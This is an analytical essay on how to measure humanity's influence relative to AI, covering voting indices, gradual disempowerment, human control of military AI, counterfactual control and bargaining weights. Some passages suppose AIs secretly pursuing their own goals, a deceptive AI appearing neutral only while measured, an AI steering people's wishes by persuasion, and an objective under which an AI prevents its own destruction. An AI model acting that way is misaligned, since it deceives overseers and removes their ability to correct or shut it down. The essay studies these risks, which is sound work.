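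The sociologist James Coleman suggested in 1971 that the power to prevent action and the power to start it need separate measures. If three voters must all agree, any one of them can veto a proposal that would otherwise pass. But seven of the eight possible combinations of votes defeat the proposal, and a given voter could make it pass by switching sides in only one of those seven, when the other two are in favour. A veto is therefore most useful to people who like things as they are. If AIs already ran the electricity grid, a human veto over new laws wouldn't return it to human control.

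The Shapley–Shubik index adds up to one for a different reason, which is that it defines power as a party's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. This makes sense if the AI with one vote would sell it for computing power. Coleman objected that most votes decide whether to do something, with no prize to divide. If the AI cares about the law itself, the chance that its vote decides the result is a better measure. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that power as a share of a prize can be made a consistent concept.

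### Why governments serve people

Voting indices measure only the power that comes from the rules. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful. Four countries had ten votes each in the EU's Council of Ministers in 1995, but their actual influence also depended on their diplomats, their political weight and how much they cared about each issue.

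All governments today have human leaders, so humanity's formal share of political power is 100%. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Many of these countries' governments still build schools and hospitals, which votes alone can't explain.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labor, taxes and military service. States also need most citizens to obey the law without being forced to, which is much cheaper than policing everyone. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for public schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their police, and they have to worry about uprisings and coups.

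AI could weaken each of these reasons. If machines do most of the work, a government has less to gain from educating its citizens or keeping them healthy, and less to fear from a strike.

As AI took over more work, more tax revenue would come from AI companies. Suppose a government collects $100 a year, $80 of it from people's work. If AI companies grow until the government collects $1,000, and people's work still brings in $80, its share of revenue falls from 80% to 8%. Nobody has become poorer, but the government could now manage without their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil, which can become less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

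Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families risks losing their support. Machines that replaced them might have no such ties. Automated surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grew large enough to matter, so it would depend less on people's consent.

Officials also have some of this power, because they use judgement when they apply the law. If AIs replaced them, citizens would lose officials they could question and sometimes persuade. Legislators might keep their seats but ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

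People could keep the vote, and with it a formal share of 100%, while the government had fewer and fewer reasons to respect the result. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might also be too infrequent to be much use. If AI packed ten years of change into each year, people who voted every four years would have one election for every forty years' worth of change.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate their work even if no AI seeks power, because AI officials may be cheaper and more obedient than human ones, and because a country that relied on people could fall behind its rivals.

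### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let such a process run its course. According to Jedlička, "Gradual Disempowerment" describes changes in one part of society as only reinforcing changes in others, with nothing to counteract them. But people might organise, strike or elect politicians who promise to restrict AI, and they still have to decide whether to use a technology after it is invented.

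Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can make a bank fail if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a sudden political upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity and thinks it could slow, redirect or reverse the trends that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

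Kulveit and colleagues consider part of this objection. They accept that people might notice what was happening but think coordinating to stop it would be difficult. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Protest might also become less effective at a time when people had more reason to protest.

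Both sides could be right at different times. Strikes and protests are most likely to work while governments still need workers and soldiers, so their success depends heavily on how early people object. Politicians in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have acted early by passing laws against AI personhood. Those laws protect people's formal position but don't keep the state dependent on human work.

Losing influence also matters less if people can get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when people cannot realistically reverse it, and notes that this could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. As with the AI-run investment fund, handing over decisions doesn't by itself amount to disempowerment if people can still take them back.

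### Who commands force

If a government loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on coercive power, the ability to make others comply through force or the threat of it. Counting weapons is a poor way to measure this power. 80,000 Hours points to several coups in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. An AI that controlled 2% of an army might therefore succeed if the rest stayed out, while one that controlled 40% might fail if the other 60% fought back.

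Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people to help, and any of them could refuse or warn others. With enough automated weapons, a small group might not need anyone else's help. 80,000 Hours describes three ways this could happen. A government might build military AIs to obey the president personally, even against the law. Someone might secretly train them to be loyal to a person or company. Or an attacker might hack many of these systems at once.

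In the first case, humanity's share of command would still be 100% because the president is human, but nearly everyone else would have lost their part of it. If the AIs were secretly pursuing their own goals, people would have lost command too, but they might not find out until the AIs disobeyed an important order.

A human can be formally in charge of a decision but have little influence over it. Suppose an AI recommends 960 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift. The officer has 30 seconds for each one, sees only the AI's summary, and approves them all. A machine that always pressed "yes" would have approved the same targets. Another officer with the same title might have an hour for each target, separate sources of information, and real freedom to refuse. The formal measure counts both cases as human control.

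A recent agreement between the United States and China has the same weakness. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" but then saying that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". The second wording could let an AI act alone in a minor clash, even one that might grow into a war.

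During a visit to Washington that September, Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But the only AI results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) after that visit are regular talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents. China's account of the November meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

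*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Both could satisfy Bessent's description of it by giving an officer 30 seconds to approve or reject each target. The agreement may still be useful, because a person who has to approve an attack has a chance to stop it. But it requires only that someone be involved, so by this standard humanity's share of military command could be 100% in two armies that give people very different amounts of control.

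### What could be observed

Statisticians could try to track people's real power by counting how often they use it, such as how many of an AI's proposals human officials reject. But a veto can work without being used, because proposers tend to avoid proposals they know will fail. If the number of vetoes drops to zero, the AI may have learned either what people want or how to get them to accept proposals that serve its own goals.

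A better test would be to slip some bad proposals in among the real ones without telling the officials. Their approval of the real proposals would mean much more if they rejected 95 out of 100 bad ones than if they rejected only five. The test might still miss the most important cases, since officials who catch ordinary mistakes could be fooled by an AI that was trying to deceive them.

Refused orders are also hard to interpret. An army in which nobody refuses might have decent commanders, frightened soldiers or machines that always obey. Counting how many people an operation needs may be more useful. If an illegal order requires 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If ten people can carry it out with automated weapons, the chance that any of them refuses is less than 10%. This count leaves out what happens after a refusal,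 when commanders may give the job to someone else.

The share of government revenue that comes from people's work is probably the easiest of these quantities to measure, since tax offices already record much of it. A steady fall would be a warning that the government needed its citizens less. But this figure would miss any influence that owners of AI companies may have through the taxes those companies pay. A low figure also doesn't always mean that citizens have lost control. Norway gets a large part of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, although it was already one before it found the oil.

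A high figure can be just as misleading. Work gives people power over a government only if they can refuse to do it. A state that relies on forced labour may get most of its revenue from people who have no say in how it spends the money.

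## Influence as control over what happens

A state that relies on forced labour would carry on much as before if its workers wanted something different. This suggests a way to define a group's influence without counting votes, money or any other resource. The group's counterfactual control is how much events would change if the group wanted something different and the rest of the world stayed the same.

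### A formula for control

Suppose *w* and *v* are two different wishes that a group might have, picked at random from a list, and *X*(*w*) is what would happen if the group wanted *w*. The simplest formula takes the average distance between the two outcomes:

*D* = average of *d*(*X*(*w*), *X*(*v*))

The distance *d* is 0 if the outcomes are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible.

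The trouble with *D* is that it counts movement in any direction. Suppose a town can have either a park or a car park, and the mayor always builds whichever one the residents don't want. The result depends entirely on their wishes, so *D* is 1, but they never get their way. A better formula judges both outcomes by what the group wants:

*C* = average of [*u*(*X*(*w*), *w*) − *u*(*X*(*v*), *w*)]

Here *u*(*x*, *w*) is how well an outcome *x* suits a group that wants *w*, from 0 to 1. The first term is how well the group does when it wants *w*. The second is how well the group would do, still judged by *w*, if the world responded as though the group wanted *v*. If the mayor builds what the residents want, *C* is 1 − 0 = 1. If the mayor builds the opposite, *C* is 0 − 1 = −1. If the mayor builds a park regardless, the two terms are equal and *C* is 0, even if the residents wanted a park.

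Holding the rest of the world fixed has to mean keeping the same what the other parties want and how they would respond, not what they do. An obedient AI acts differently when its owner wants something different, so holding its actions fixed would make the owner look powerless.

The formula varies wishes rather than choices, and this distinction also matters. A toddler alone in the control room of a power station could black out a city by pressing the right button. The toddler's choices make an enormous difference, but the toddler can't make events follow their wishes without knowing what the buttons do. People who deploy AI systems they don't understand could be in the same position.

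The formula works well for the AI data centre whose power people can switch off. *C* is high if they would cut the power to projects they disliked, and low if they would never dare to.

But the answer depends on which possible wishes are listed and how much each one counts. Suppose an AI grants 99 out of 100 kinds of request and refuses only to be switched off. If every kind counts equally, people have about 99% control. Someone who thinks being able to switch the AI off matters more than all the other requests combined would put people's control below 50%.

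### What a party could achieve

A related idea is that power is the ability to achieve many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a formula for an agent that moves step by step between states of the world. A goal gives each state a reward, and a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. The agent's power in state *s* is

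POWER(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the largest discounted total of rewards the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The formula then averages over possible goals, for example by drawing each state's reward at random between 0 and 1.

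An agent in a dead end gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

The agent in the dead end scores 1/2 although it can't do anything, because a random state suits a random goal moderately well. If we subtract the 1/2 that comes from luck, the agent in the dead end scores 0 and the agent with a choice of two states scores 1/6. These are also the values of *C* for an agent that always picks its best option.

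The two measures give different results when a party doesn't make the best use of its options. For example, someone might own a safe full of money and have the key, but not know what the key opens. In principle, they could achieve a great deal, and Turner and colleagues assume in their formula that they would open the safe. In practice, the money stays in the safe regardless of what they want.

POWER also depends on which goals the average includes. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They reply that for most ways of weighting the possible goals, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a similar state with fewer.

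Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from what people would really do, including their mistakes. For each goal a person might have, they estimate a capability *c*, which is the probability that the person reaches it, reduced for any delay. The person's power in bits is then

*I* = log₂(sum of *c*² over all possible goals)

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. Squaring the chance of reaching each goal favours reliability. Two goals that a person can reach for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, even though the chances add up to two in both cases. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above one but prefer two.

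The formula accounts for mistakes, so adding options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With two options, they pick correctly 88% of the time and have 0.63 bits of power. With six, they are right only 60% of the time but have 1.09 bits, because they have more to choose from. With 20, they are right 28% of the time and their power falls to 0.65 bits, about the same as with two.

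To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂(sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all people)

The number *ξ* sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. If *ξ* is 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If one has 10 bits and the other has none, their combined power is about zero. The formula is meant as a goal for an AI that should protect the weak, and it makes sense for that purpose. It makes less sense as a measure of humanity's influence, because adding a third person with 3 bits to the first pair reduces the total from 2 bits to 1.4.

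Bits are also hard to turn into shares, because the result depends on whether one counts the bits or the reachable goals they represent. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI could increase people's power while gaining even more itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Suppose people and the AI each start with 10 bits, then people rise to 12 and the AI to 20. Humanity's share of the bits falls from 50% to 37.5%. But 12 bits correspond to about 4,000 reachable goals and 20 bits to about a million, so humanity's share of the reachable goals falls from 50% to 0.4%.

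People can gain a wider range of attainable goals at the expense of control. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI pursuing their objective would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. People could achieve more with the AI than without it, but they would no longer control whether it existed.

### How well an AI serves different goals

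Even an obedient AI may be better at carrying out some wishes than others. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, proposed testing for this by applying the same AI method to many different goals. The tester would measure how much better things went for each goal than if the AI had done nothing, then take the standard deviation of these gains across all the goals. A small standard deviation would mean that the method helped about equally with each goal.

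A commenter objected that some goals are harder than others. Almost any capable AI will do more for someone who wants paperclips than for someone who wants perpetual motion machines, so the gains will vary widely even if the method is neutral. Hubinger later replaced the gains with optimisation power, a measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky that scores an action relative to the other possible actions. It equals −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the fraction of possible actions that would serve the goal at least as well as the one the AI took. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the optimisation power is 10 bits.

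Hubinger extended this from single actions to a whole AI by finding the fraction *q* for which choosing at random from the best *q* of actions would do as well as the AI. The AI is neutral if this measure of its optimisation power varies little across the goals people might give it. The measure puts hard and easy goals on the same scale, but it doesn't work for the goal of building a perpetual motion machine, because all actions fail equally and so can't be ranked.

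Hubinger's example is an AI that faithfully serves Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state. Suppose it has 20 bits of optimisation power for making money and 5 for the other goal, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5. Pichai might give it more and more resources because it earns so much, or because competitors use similar systems, and his other aims would lose out. People would still command the AI, but they would have much more control over profits than over everything else they cared about.

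We can't tell whose goals an AI serves from how much optimisation power it has. If an AI with 20 bits of optimisation power ignores what people want, they have no control over what it does. A neutral AI could serve anyone equally well, including a thief.

Another commenter pointed out that a deceptive AI could fool the test by appearing neutral when it knew someone was measuring it. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the AI's internal method rather than its output, but agreed that an AI that plans beyond its current task could still cheat.

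### When control doesn't add up to 100%

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to build a bridge, and all vote yes. If any one of them had not wanted the bridge, it would still have been built, so each person has zero control. If none of them had wanted it, it would not have been built, so together they have complete control. Humanity's control therefore has to be measured by what would happen if everyone's wishes changed at once, not by adding up what each person could have changed alone.

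The same thing can happen between people and an AI. If both want a bridge and either could build it alone, neither side's wishes make a difference. Vetoes have the opposite effect. If a dam needs both sides' approval and both approve, each has 100% control because either could have stopped it.

| Rule | What each side wants | People's control | AI's control | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can build | Both want to build | 0% | 0% | 0% |
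| Both must agree | Both want to build | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Both must agree | Neither wants to build | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both must agree | Only people want to build | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who reports that people have 100% control may be right even if an AI also has 100%. The figures can also change just because one side changes its mind, even if the rules stay the same.

We could instead average over everything the other side might want, as Penrose's voting measure does. If two sides each have a veto and every combination of wishes is equally likely, each side has 50% control. But if three parties have vetoes, each has only 25%, as in the earlier example of a unanimity rule, so the total is 75%. Averaging also gives weight to wishes that the AI may never have. If an AI will certainly oppose every dam, people have no control over dams, even if a different AI might have agreed.

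The Shapley value, which the Shapley–Shubik index applies to voting, forces the shares to add up. Let *v*(*S*) be how much a group *S* could control if its members acted together, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everyone. The parties again join one at a time, and a party's Shapley value is the average credit it gets for the control that its arrival adds:

*φ*(*i*) = average over all joining orders of [*v*(*B* and *i*) − *v*(*B*)]

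*B* is the group of parties that joined before *i*. The credits in every order add up to 1, so their averages do too. Each of the 100 voters gets 1% of the control over the bridge, however they voted. When people and an AI each have a veto over the dam, each side gets 50%.

But when either side can build the bridge alone, each also gets 50%, because whichever joins first gets all the credit. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, even though people need the AI's permission to act in only one of them.

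Humanity's share also depends on who counts as a separate party. If 99 people and an AI must all agree before anything happens, each of the hundred parties gets 1%, and humanity's share is 99%. If the people always act together and count as one party, their share is 50%, so listing them separately would almost double it.

Shapley values scaled to add up to 100% can also hide a loss shared by everyone, as the Banzhaf index does. Nobody can observe most of the numbers the calculation needs, because twenty parties, for example, can form more than a million groups, and few of those groups will ever act together.

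### Getting what you want by luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1980 that success in getting what you want has two parts. Luck is how often you would get it without intervening, and decisiveness is the difference intervening makes. If people get what they want 95% of the time, and would have got it 90% of the time anyway, their success is mostly luck. The second term of *C* removes luck in a similar way.

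People can get nearly everything they want and still have little power over what happens, if they get it only because an AI's aims happen to match theirs. If they then changed their minds about something important, the outcome would stay the same.

An AI that anticipates people's wishes can look just like one whose own aims happen to match those wishes, because in both cases people are satisfied without giving orders. But the first AI would have acted differently if people had wanted something different, so people have control over it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask for something unusual that the AI would have no reason of its own to do.

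Keith Dowding, another political theorist, described some groups as systematically lucky because the way society works gives them what they want without any effort. Business owners, for example, may benefit because governments of every party want economic growth. Citizens have probably had some of this luck too. To the extent that governments built schools because they needed skilled workers, and not because parents demanded them, parents got what they wanted without controlling it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that AI will make governments need people less is therefore partly about people losing this luck. People could become much worse off without a comparable fall in their measured control, because some of what they had came from luck.

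### Wishes that an AI has shaped

Suppose ten towns want ten different things, and over several years an AI persuades all of them to want a stadium. It then builds ten stadiums. If we measure the towns' control by varying what they want now, they have full control, because the AI would build a library for any town that asked for one. But they have none if we instead vary what they wanted before the AI started persuading them, because every town would still have ended up with a stadium.

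We can also vary what the AI wants. If it had preferred swimming pools, the towns would have asked for those, so the AI has full control too. This describes the case better than saying only that people got what they asked for.

Measuring control from the earlier date has a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A town that dropped its plan for a factory after learning that the ground was unstable hasn't lost control. Every wish has causes, and many, such as upbringing and advertising, are older than AI. A reasonable test is whether the persuasion would have worked equally well for a bad idea. If the AI could have talked the towns into wanting almost anything, their new wishes are better evidence of its persuasiveness than of the stadium's merits.

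Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. They treat a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks the AI to decide who is right in every family argument gives it the chance to replace their judgement.

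A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but the rate for each was still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

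They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it immediately. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but their method relied on users returning to the same conversation and expressing regret, so it would miss people who had no regrets because the AI had successfully changed their values.

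Users' ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

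The study is good evidence that some people hand over personal decisions to AI, but weak evidence of how much control they lose, because it can't show what they would have believed or done otherwise. Without the AI, a user who asks for a breakup message might have written nearly the same one or copied it from a friend. An experiment that randomly gave some people access to an AI and compared their decisions with those of people without access would come closer to measuring control. It still wouldn't measure whether people's decisions affect the world, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition.

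### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the figure for March as 1%, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

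People can have complete control over the direction of Anthropic's research even while Claude leads 26% of the work, because leading a task is different from deciding what it is for. They have that control if, when the company's staff wanted a different kind of model, Claude would lead 26% of the work on that model instead. The 26% estimate therefore doesn't show that people have 74% of the control. It also relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

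The figure also doesn't put an upper limit on Claude's control. If Claude chose the data for training the next model, that one task could affect the model's aims more than all the others combined. To measure Claude's control, we would have to know how different the next model would be if Claude had wanted something else.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gets closer to measuring control by looking at who made which decisions in about 400,000 programming sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This suggests that people still set the goals. But the way an AI carries out a task can matter more than the task itself, for example if it leaves a security hole that nobody notices.

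Anthropic also reports on whether people could intervene. According to KSL, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. Screening gives people some control if it stops the actions they would object to, but the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through.

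Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on privileged access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

A company could test control more directly by giving copies of the same agent different instructions. Suppose half the copies try to make a program as fast as possible and half try to make it as easy to read as possible. Judges then see each program and guess which instruction its author received. If they are right half the time, the instructions made no visible difference. If they are right 75% of the time, Penrose's formula, 2*r* − 1, gives a score of 50%. Nobody can rerun an economy or a government, so any figure for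 people's control over those must rely on a model of what would have happened otherwise.

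## Influence as the weight of human values in the outcome

Influence can also be measured using only the final outcome and what else was achievable, whereas control compares what happened with what would have happened if people had wanted something else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano suggests that the long-run future depends roughly on which outcomes are achievable and how much influence each set of preferences has. He treats what is achievable as almost fixed, so unless people's decisions cause extinction, they mainly change the relative weights of different preferences. On this view, humanity's share is the weight of human values in the compromise that the future reflects.

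### Reading weights from an outcome

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no achievable alternative would be better for one party without being worse for another. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that everyone preferred. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, but that it could be hard.

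If an outcome is efficient, it has weights. Describe each party's preferences by a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the party likes better. Suppose the achievable set is convex, meaning that the average of any two achievable results is also achievable, for example by drawing lots. Every efficient outcome then maximises

*w* × (people's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (AI's utility)

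for some *w* from 0 to 1, which is people's weight. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe this as a well-known result. Diffractor (2022), in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explains how to find the weights. Plot each achievable outcome as a point, with people's utility on one axis and the AI's on the other. The efficient outcomes lie along the outer edge of the resulting shape. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any of these points without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives *w*.

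Suppose there are 100 units of matter near Earth and 100 far away. People value a near unit at 1 and a far unit at 0.1, and an AI values them the other way round. Either party would get a value of 110 from owning all the matter. If people take all the near matter and the AI takes all the far matter, each owns half the total and gets a value of 100, which is 91% of its maximum.

| What people get | Share of matter | People's score, as % of maximum | AI's score, as % of maximum | People's weight |
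|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near, no far | 50% | 91% | 91% | 9% to 91% |
| Half of near, no far | 25% | 45% | 95% | 9% |
| All near, half of far | 75% | 95% | 45% | 91% |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | None fits |

No weight fits the last row, because both parties would gain by swapping. Almost any weight fits the first row. Giving a near unit to people adds *w* to the total, while giving it to the AI adds only 0.1 × (1 − *w*), so people should get it whenever *w* is above 1/11. By the same reasoning, the AI should get the far units whenever *w* is below 10/11. Someone who saw only the outcome couldn't tell whether people's weight was 10% or 90%.

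If people had no use for far matter and the AI had none for near matter, people could get everything they wanted even if their utility had a weight of zero. But the near matter could also go to waste, since the formula would ignore people's utility. Che and colleagues deal with this by maximising in rounds, with later rounds choosing among the outcomes that tied in earlier ones.

The opposite problem appears if both parties value all 200 units at 1. The formula then gives everything to people if *w* is above 1/2 and to the AI if it is below. Any division in between, such as 198 units to 2, is possible only if *w* is exactly 1/2. Weight matches share of matter if both parties have logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of their holdings is worth the same to them. In that case, a weight of 99% gives people exactly 99% of the matter.

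How much two parties can both gain therefore depends on how their wishes differ. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) imagines one group building an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way while another fills all the other accessible galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible. Both could get nearly everything they want, even if one group was much smaller. But Forethought expects little gain from trade between parties that value all resources in proportion to their quantity, wherever and whenever they are available. An exception is when the same matter can serve both sides. If one group wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they could build a single society of beings who are both, and there would be no obvious way to divide its matter between the two groups when counting what each holds.

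People's weight can also change under an agreement with an AI. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), when parties hold different beliefs, an efficient policy gives more weight over time to whoever predicts better. Suppose people start with 60% of the weight and an AI with 40%, and people think an event has a 20% chance while the AI thinks it has an 80% chance. If the event happens, each side's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave. The results are 0.12 for people and 0.32 for the AI, so people's share of the total falls to 27%. Both sides could agree to this in advance because each expects its own predictions to be right.

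### How to compare two utility scales

The units of a utility function are arbitrary, just as length can be measured in metres or feet. Suppose people's weight is 60% and the AI's is 40%. Multiplying all the AI's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but its weight must then fall from 0.4 to 0.04 to produce the same choices. People's share of the total weight becomes 0.6/0.64, or 94%. A figure such as 60% therefore has no meaning without a rule for comparing the two scales.

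The range rule sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces the idea to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, whom the economist Kenneth Arrow credited in 1951. The variance rule gives every party's utilities the same spread, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation across all the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers this rule.

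Suppose there are ten possible uses for a galaxy. People would be happy with any of five and think the rest are worthless. An AI wants only one, which isn't among people's five. Under the range rule, each side gives 1 to the uses it wants and 0 to the others. The variance rule divides each side's scores by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for people and 0.3 for the AI, so a use that people want scores 2 and the one the AI wants scores 3.3.

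If a treaty gives people 60% of the weight, a use that people want wins under the range rule, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the AI's favourite wins under the variance rule, by 1.33 to 1.2. People would need more than 62.5% of the weight to get their way under the variance rule. Priorities that count as 60% human under the range rule count as 71% human under the variance rule.

The objection to the range rule is that it favours anyone who divides all options into good and bad. The normalization paper's main example involves moral theories, though its arguments are meant to apply to people too. In it, someone has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can get, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The range rule treats a single lie as being as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. As a result, the 1%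 theory determines the choice almost every time lying is an option.

However, *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* shows that adding up utilities scaled by the range rule does better for each person, on average over certain kinds of random future bargains, than any other method whose results don't depend on the original units.

Both rules depend on which options are listed. Suppose we add an eleventh use for the galaxy that is as bad for people as their favourites are good, and that the AI considers worthless. People's range doubles, so priorities that were 60% human under the range rule become 75% human, even if nobody would choose the new option. The variance rule also requires deciding how much each option counts towards the spread.

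A different approach avoids comparing units by multiplying gains instead of adding utilities. Che and colleagues relate efficient outcomes to a general form of Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two parties, it maximises

(people's gain)^*p* × (AI's gain)^(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is people's bargaining power, and each party's gain is measured from what it would get without an agreement. Multiplying the AI's utilities by ten multiplies every possible result by the same number, so the best outcome does not change.

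Suppose neither side would get any of the 200 identical units without an agreement. If people get 198 units and the AI gets 2, people's bargaining power is 99%, whereas the weighted sum gave 50%. But if people would have had 180 units anyway and the AI none, people gain 18 units from the agreement and the AI gains 2, so people's bargaining power is only 90%. We no longer need a common scale, but we need to know what would happen without an agreement.

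### Threats

A party can try to change what would happen without an agreement. Christiano's example is a minority with 1% of the world that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because if it split into 99 groups and each also demanded half, the demands would total 50 times what exists.

Nash's original solution gives both sides equal bargaining power. Suppose people hold 99 of 100 units, the other side holds 1, and both sides value the units equally. If each side would keep its own holdings if talks failed, there is nothing to gain from a deal, and people keep 99. If everything would be destroyed instead, the solution maximises *x* × (100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of units people get, and each side gets 50. People could still get 99 if their bargaining power was 99%, but their holdings are no reason to expect that much power, since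 they would lose them if talks failed.

Diminishing returns don't change the result, as long as destruction would leave both sides equally badly off. With logarithmic utility, people's weight would still fall from 99% to 50% before anyone had destroyed or taken anything.

Smaller threats can also be profitable. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. If Bob believes her, he should be glad to pay, because under Nash's solution he would pay $4,750. But if he refuses, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so he might reasonably doubt that she would do it.

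Alice could make the threat credible by giving up her ability to back down, for example by connecting the button to a timer that stops only if Bob pays. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists reducing one's own freedom of action as one of three ways to gain credibility. He also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the party making it. An AI that would lose everything along with people could therefore still make a credible threat.

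If both sides know in advance that they will use Nash's solution, each has a reason to choose the fallback that most improves its own result, so threats become part of the theory. In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi worked out the consequences for any number of players. As Diffractor explains, the best threats matter much more to the other side than to the party making them, and the other side can't avoid them. Diffractor thinks it would be a terrible idea to adopt this solution automatically, because it rewards parties for inventing nastier threats.

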